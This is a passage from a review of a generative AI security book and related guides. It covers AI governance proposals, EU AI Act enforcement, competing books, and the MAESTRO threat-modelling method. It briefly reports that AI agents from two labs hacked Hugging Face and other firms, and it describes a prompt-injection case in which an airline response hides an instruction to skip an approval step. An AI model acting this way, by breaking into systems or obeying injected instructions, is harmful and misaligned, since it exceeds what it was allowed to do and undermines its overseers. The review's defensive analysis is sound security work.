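The chapter's 31 references are mostly launch announcements, vendors' pages and news reports, and judging by their titles, none is an independent test, so the chapter isn't a buying guide. One of the six products for data privacy and LLM security is PrivateGPT, from Private AI, whose chief executive co-wrote the chapter. If a tool changes owner, the bank in the earlier example should review it again, because the new owner may handle prompts differently.

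### An atomic energy agency for AI?

Chapter 3 opens with an argument for global coordination. Huang and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example of constructive oversight of a complex technology. The agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries aren't diverting material to weapons.

The argument for an AI counterpart to the IAEA is that national rules leave gaps, because a model trained in one country can cause harm in any other. A country that regulates strictly may also fear falling behind one that doesn't, and shared rules with inspections would make restraint less of a disadvantage. The IAEA shows that rival states can accept inspectors when they get something in return, such as access to civilian nuclear technology.

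The main objection is that software is much harder to count and inspect than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal containers and install cameras. The agency assumes 8 kg of plutonium might be enough for a bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy matters. If someone copies a model, nothing goes missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive.

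Supporters can reply that inspectors could track who is able to train the largest models, because the hardware can be counted. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt needs 100 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 80,000 American homes.

This reply is valid but limited, since a chip count shows a site's capacity without showing how the site uses it. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it, and as training methods improve, the same chips produce more capable models. Counting hardware would help enforce an agreement about large training runs but would do little about models that already exist.

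Inspections are only part of the IAEA's work. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws instead on the agency's nuclear safety rules, which cover how operators prevent accidents. This part of the comparison is stronger because common safety standards don't require anyone to count copies of a model. The UN General Assembly has since taken a smaller step. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but has no power to inspect anyone.

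### Eight jurisdictions, then and now

The rest of chapter 3 compares eight jurisdictions and describes the work of the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations. With 14 topics in at most 40 pages, each gets less than three pages on average. A Stanford report, *Regulating Under Uncertainty*, places regulatory approaches on a spectrum, with the mostly hands-off United States at one end, China's direct control at the other, and the EU in between, where regulators and companies work out rules together.

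The law has changed in all eight since the authors finished, so the table gives one later development for each.

| Jurisdiction | Position in November 2023 | A later change |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act still under negotiation | In force since August 2024, amended in July 2026 |
| China | Interim rules for GenAI services | Mandatory labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 |
| US | New executive order on AI safety | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
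| UK | Existing regulators apply general principles | A 2025 act loosened limits on automated decisions |
| Japan | Voluntary guidelines | An AI promotion act in May 2025, without fines |
| India | New data protection act | Detailed rules under that act in November 2025 |
| Singapore | Voluntary framework and testing tools | New voluntary frameworks for GenAI (2024) and agents (2026) |
| Australia | Voluntary principles | The government dropped plans for mandatory AI guardrails in December 2025 |

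The American order, issued on 30 October 2023, four weeks before the book's cut-off, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order cannot itself repeal a state law, so companies still have to check the laws of the states where they operate. The legal research service DataGuidance lists AI laws in California, Colorado, Texas and Utah, as well as New York's local rules on automated employment decisions, which are the first ones to check for a company with a résumé screener.

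### What the EU now requires

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act ten days after the book's cut-off, so chapter 3 can describe only a draft. The EU has since amended the final law through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main dates are in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions and AI literacy rules |
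| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the duties already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

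The high-risk rules for recruitment and credit scoring were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems already on the market when the rules start, the rules apply only after a significant design change, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, so it is risky for a private company to rely heavily on this exemption.

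The amendments also softened the duty to train staff. Companies now have to take measures to help employees understand AI well enough, rather than ensure that they do.

The December 2026 ban makes some familiar security controls a legal matter. A provider can break it unintentionally if its system foreseeably produces the banned material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection. A company that offers an image generator should therefore keep records of how it tested its safeguards.

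### Who enforces the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act's 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model. The office therefore usually oversees a model developer's chatbot, while a national authority normally oversees a bank's assistant built on another company's model.

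Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require fixes and fine model providers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. A company that obstructs an inspection may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues.

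In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its new powers, including fines, for cases where talks aren't enough.

The first such case may be close. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. But the AI Act may not apply, since *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contest its reach. If the act doesn't cover such an incident, a provider might have no duty under it to report one, so companies that depend on a model should have contracts that require prompt notice of incidents.

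## How the book was received and how it compares with other guides

### Forewords, notices and ratings

There is little evidence of how readers received the book, and the warmest praise comes from the least independent sources. Huang credits 14 people with reviewing it and writing forewords or recommendations, and several have ties to him or a co-author. Jim Reavis runs the CSA, where Huang co-chaired two working groups, and Caleb Sima chaired the CSA's AI Safety Initiative. Leon Derczynski, like Huang, belonged to the core team behind the OWASP list. Una Wang heads LingoAI, which Henry Wang, a co-author of chapter 4, advised. Such ties are normal in a small field, and people like Sunil Jain, chief security architect at SAP, are qualified to judge whether a security book makes sense. But a publisher has no reason to print a lukewarm recommendation, so buyers can't use the forewords to tell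 a good book from an average one.

*Towards Secure AI Week 15*, a newsletter from the security company Adversa AI, called the book a "vital resource" ten days after the e-book came out. The notice lists the book's subjects but doesn't discuss any of its examples or weaknesses, so it could have been written from the table of contents alone.

Palo Alto Networks' policy guide is better evidence, because its writers used the book. The guide credits the book only for the figure with six policy priorities, but it may have drawn on more. The guide's table of eight resources includes all six that chapter 4 recommends, and the guide's steps on access governance and data management match headings in that chapter. A large security vendor evidently found at least part of chapter 4 practical enough to reuse, but this isn't evidence about the other nine chapters.

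In January 2026, the Goodreads page for Huang and colleagues' book showed two ratings, of four stars and three, and no written reviews. Two ratings are too few to show what readers think of the book, since a third could lower the average from 3.5 to 2.7 or raise it to 4.

Searches turned up no full independent review of Huang and colleagues' book, no reading list that assigns it and no usable citation count. The online shop VitalSource sells it as an e-textbook, so courses can easily adopt it, but that doesn't show that any have. The PhilArchive record for the eighth chapter, *From LLMOps to DevSecOps for GenAI*, shows no citations, but PhilArchive is a philosophy archive and would miss most citations in security papers. An online catalogue of LLM security literature tags the book "reviewed", but the entry has only a one-sentence description.

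None of this means that the book is bad. Even a proper review might not have helped much, judging by Help Net Security's reviews of two competitors, which mention no faults. Help Net Security calls Steve Wilson's *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* a "must-read" and John Sotiropoulos's *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* "a serious reference".

Ordinary readers were less enthusiastic about Wilson's book, which averages about 3.7 stars from 45 Goodreads ratings. Within weeks of publication, one reader found its coverage "very generic", and in September 2026 another called it "out of date, but a solid and fun read". Huang's book is almost seven months older and is probably out of date too, but nobody has written about that.

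### Which guide for which job

Huang's book treats GenAI security as a program that a whole organisation runs, so it also covers law, policy and the use of AI for defence. Most other guides start from the position of a developer protecting an application or an attacker trying to break it. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on the reader's task.

*The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* (Wilson, 2024) is an easier starting point than Huang's book for a developer who is adding an LLM to a product. Wilson leads the OWASP project on LLM risks, and the book explains how more than 400 experts arrived at the project's list of risks. According to Help Net Security, it shows how each kind of vulnerability works and uses real breaches as case studies. It also applies the OWASP list to the films *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Independence Day*. At 200 pages it is shorter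 than Huang's book, but it gives a developer more to use, since Huang's chapters on data, applications and operations total only 98 pages.

A tester who has to attack the company's own systems needs Sotiropoulos's 586-page *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*. Readers build simple models, then poison their training data, plant backdoors and tamper with their code. Later they build a chatbot, inject prompts into it and poison the documents it retrieves. The exercises take time, but a tester who has poisoned a document index will know much better what to look for in the company's own. Farlow's *Practical AI Security* takes a similar approach, with more than 30 demonstrations in Python, and covers agents.

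The closest rival to Huang's book has almost the same title. Rana and Chicone (2025), in *Generative AI Security: Defense, Threats, and Vulnerabilities*, cover AI-powered security tools, attacks that use AI, the protection of AI systems, and compliance, so Huang's book isn't the only broad one. Their cases include breaches at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which happened too late for Huang's book to cover. One chapter ends with three case studies: a small organisation secures a customer chatbot, a medium-sized one defends against model copying, and a large one deals with poisoned training data. For a security manager who wants a single broad book, Rana and Chicone's is the better first choice because it is 20 months newer. Huang's chapter 3 still seems to offer more for comparing national laws, although its coverage of every jurisdiction needs updating.

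Huang also co-wrote a competing book, *AI-Native LLM Security* (Malik, Huang and Dawson, 2025), which is for security architects, machine-learning engineers and managers who already know the basics. It has a chapter on trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and another on business goals and regulation. The second of its three parts is built around the OWASP list.

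That book was also hard to keep current. In the preface, Malik and colleagues write that the project began almost two years before publication, so they added appendices on newer developments. One appendix maps the 2023 OWASP list to the 2025 edition, but OWASP replaced that edition eight months after the book came out, so readers now have to map the list to the newer edition themselves.

The entries in the table come from contents lists, publishers' descriptions and reviews. "Not advertised" means only that these don't mention the subject.

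| Book | Date | Intended reader | Practical exercises | Depth on attacks | Governance | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | April 2024 | CISOs, security staff, students | Review questions | About two pages per topic | Chapters on law and on security programs | One short section |
| Sotiropoulos | July 2024 | People who test and secure AI systems | Attacks on practice models | Greatest of the five | Plan based on NIST guidance | Not advertised |
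| Wilson | October 2024 | Developers, security teams | Not advertised; has case studies | Follows the OWASP list | Not advertised | Not advertised |
| Rana and Chicone | December 2025 | Security professionals, engineers, managers | Hands-on exercises | Main types, with real cases | Compliance frameworks | Not advertised |
| Malik and colleagues | December 2025 | Architects, engineers, managers | Not advertised; has examples | Follows the OWASP list | One chapter | An appendix |

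The publisher's page for Huang's volume also advertises "critical thinking exercises", which are probably the review questions. Wilson's book presumably touches on agents too, because the OWASP list already included excessive agency in 2023.

### Is breadth worth having?

Security problems often belong to no single department, which is the best argument for a broad book. Suppose a bank wants an assistant that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. The developers worry about hidden instructions in the emails, the lawyers about privacy and the purchasing team about the vendor's contract. If each group reads only its own specialist guide, they may all fail to ask who must approve a refund of €5,000. A CISO who has read even briefly about all three subjects is more likely to ask that question.

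Breadth was also worth more when the book came out, since all four of the other guides in the table are newer.

One argument against the book's breadth is that it leaves less space for each subject. Law and the defensive use of AI take up as many as 107 of its 338 pages, so no other subject is covered as fully as Sotiropoulos covers attacks.

Some parts of a broad book also go out of date sooner than others. Newcomers gain most from an overview, but they can't easily tell which parts are still reliable. Specialists can go straight to the newer material that OWASP, NIST and the CSA publish for free.

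On balance, the book's breadth helps readers who have to set up a security program and don't yet know what it should include, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to buy the book.

### Huang's later books on agents

Huang's later books fill the largest gap in the 2024 volume. *Agentic AI* (Huang, 2025) deals mostly with what agents are and how organisations use them, for example in healthcare and robotics. Safety and security come in the last of its 12 chapters, so it isn't the obvious book for a security team to buy.

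*Securing AI Agents* (Huang and Hughes, 2025) is the real sequel. It came out in October and has 373 pages on the security of AI agents, which the 2024 book barely covered. One of its 12 chapters covers identity (how a system identifies which agent is acting and what that agent may do), and others cover the protocols agents use to communicate and testing agents by attacking them. The final chapter surveys commercial products and will probably go out of date as quickly as chapter 10 of the 2024 book did.

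Reviews of this book are no more critical than reviews of the others. In a newsletter post also titled *Securing AI Agents*, Gourley calls the book "exactly what the world needs right now" and doesn't criticize it.

### How MAESTRO works

Huang's most influential later work may be MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a threat modelling method that Huang (2025) introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong in a system and which control should prevent it.

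Many security teams already do this with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist. For each part of a system, they ask about spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang argues that STRIDE and five other established methods give too little guidance on poisoned training data, agents that act unpredictably and agents that work together to cause harm.

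MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, including the documents an agent retrieves
3. Agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability (testing and monitoring)
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the others
7. Agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

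The team describes its system in these terms and goes through the threats Huang lists for each layer. It then looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another, rates every threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and keeps monitoring. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an intruder breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's store (layer 2). The next update trains the model (layer 1) on this data, which corrupts the model.

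The 2024 book already covers much of the same material as MAESTRO. Chapter 6 corresponds roughly to MAESTRO's layer 1, chapter 5 to layer 2, and parts of chapter 7 to layer 3. MAESTRO adds a search for attacks that connect the layers and a full treatment of agents that interact with one another, neither of which has a heading in the book.

### Does MAESTRO find more than STRIDE?

Bishop Fox, a security firm with no evident stake in MAESTRO, compares it with STRIDE in *Taking Maestro in Stride*, using the example of an assistant that books business flights. If the assistant only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles, STRIDE is enough, because ordinary software doing the same job would face almost the same threats. MAESTRO becomes useful once the assistant can buy tickets from outside companies. For instance, an airline's system could send back a response with a hidden instruction to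 skip the approval step. Bishop Fox recommends using both methods and mentions that some organisations treat their own agents as possible insider threats from the start.

The same article shows a weakness in the layer system by putting one problem, an agent that can alter approvals because it has too many permissions, in layer 6 in one place and layer 4 in another. Huang's original list puts tool misuse in layer 7, while a later post that Huang co-wrote discusses tools under layers 3 and 4. A team can still find the threat whichever layer it chooses. But two teams may sort the same risks differently, so a company can't reliably compare the teams by counting threats per layer.

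Bishop Fox also points out that altering approvals is tampering, which STRIDE covers. MAESTRO therefore works best as a second look at a system. The playbook *MAESTRO*, which draws on an OWASP guide from April 2025, similarly describes the method as a complement to OWASP's list of agent threats, not a replacement.

Researchers have also used MAESTRO. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies it to an agent that monitors a computer network, and *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) applies it to agents that browse the web. MAESTRO has had more visible outside use than the 2024 book, but adoption doesn't prove that a method works. Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* recommends MAESTRO, but the writer calls Huang a friend and has contributed to his books.

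In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) admit that most teams read about MAESTRO and then go back to their old scanning tools. To make the method easier to use, they built it into TITO, a free program that examines source code. They ran TITO on a sample assistant with five kinds of tools, and it found nine threats among 169 data flows.

The most prominent finding was an exposed key to the assistant's OpenAI account, which ordinary scanners also catch. The more revealing finding was that the assistant passed users' messages to the model and sent the model's answers to its tools without a permission check, and one of those tools could run any command on the computer. An ordinary scanner would flag that tool but miss that a stranger could determine the command by sending a message.

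Leath and Huang don't compare TITO's results with a threat model that experts made by hand, so it is unclear how much TITO misses. It can also produce more advice than a team can use. It made 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. Every agent with tools that they scanned had critical problems, so a company that blocked all releases with such problems might never release an agent. TITO can instead report only the threats that a change introduces, which is more practical as long as someone also deals with the old ones. Because TITO reads only code, it concentrates on layers 1 to 3, and the team still has to check the infrastructure, monitoring, compliance rules and the agent's interactions with other agents separately.
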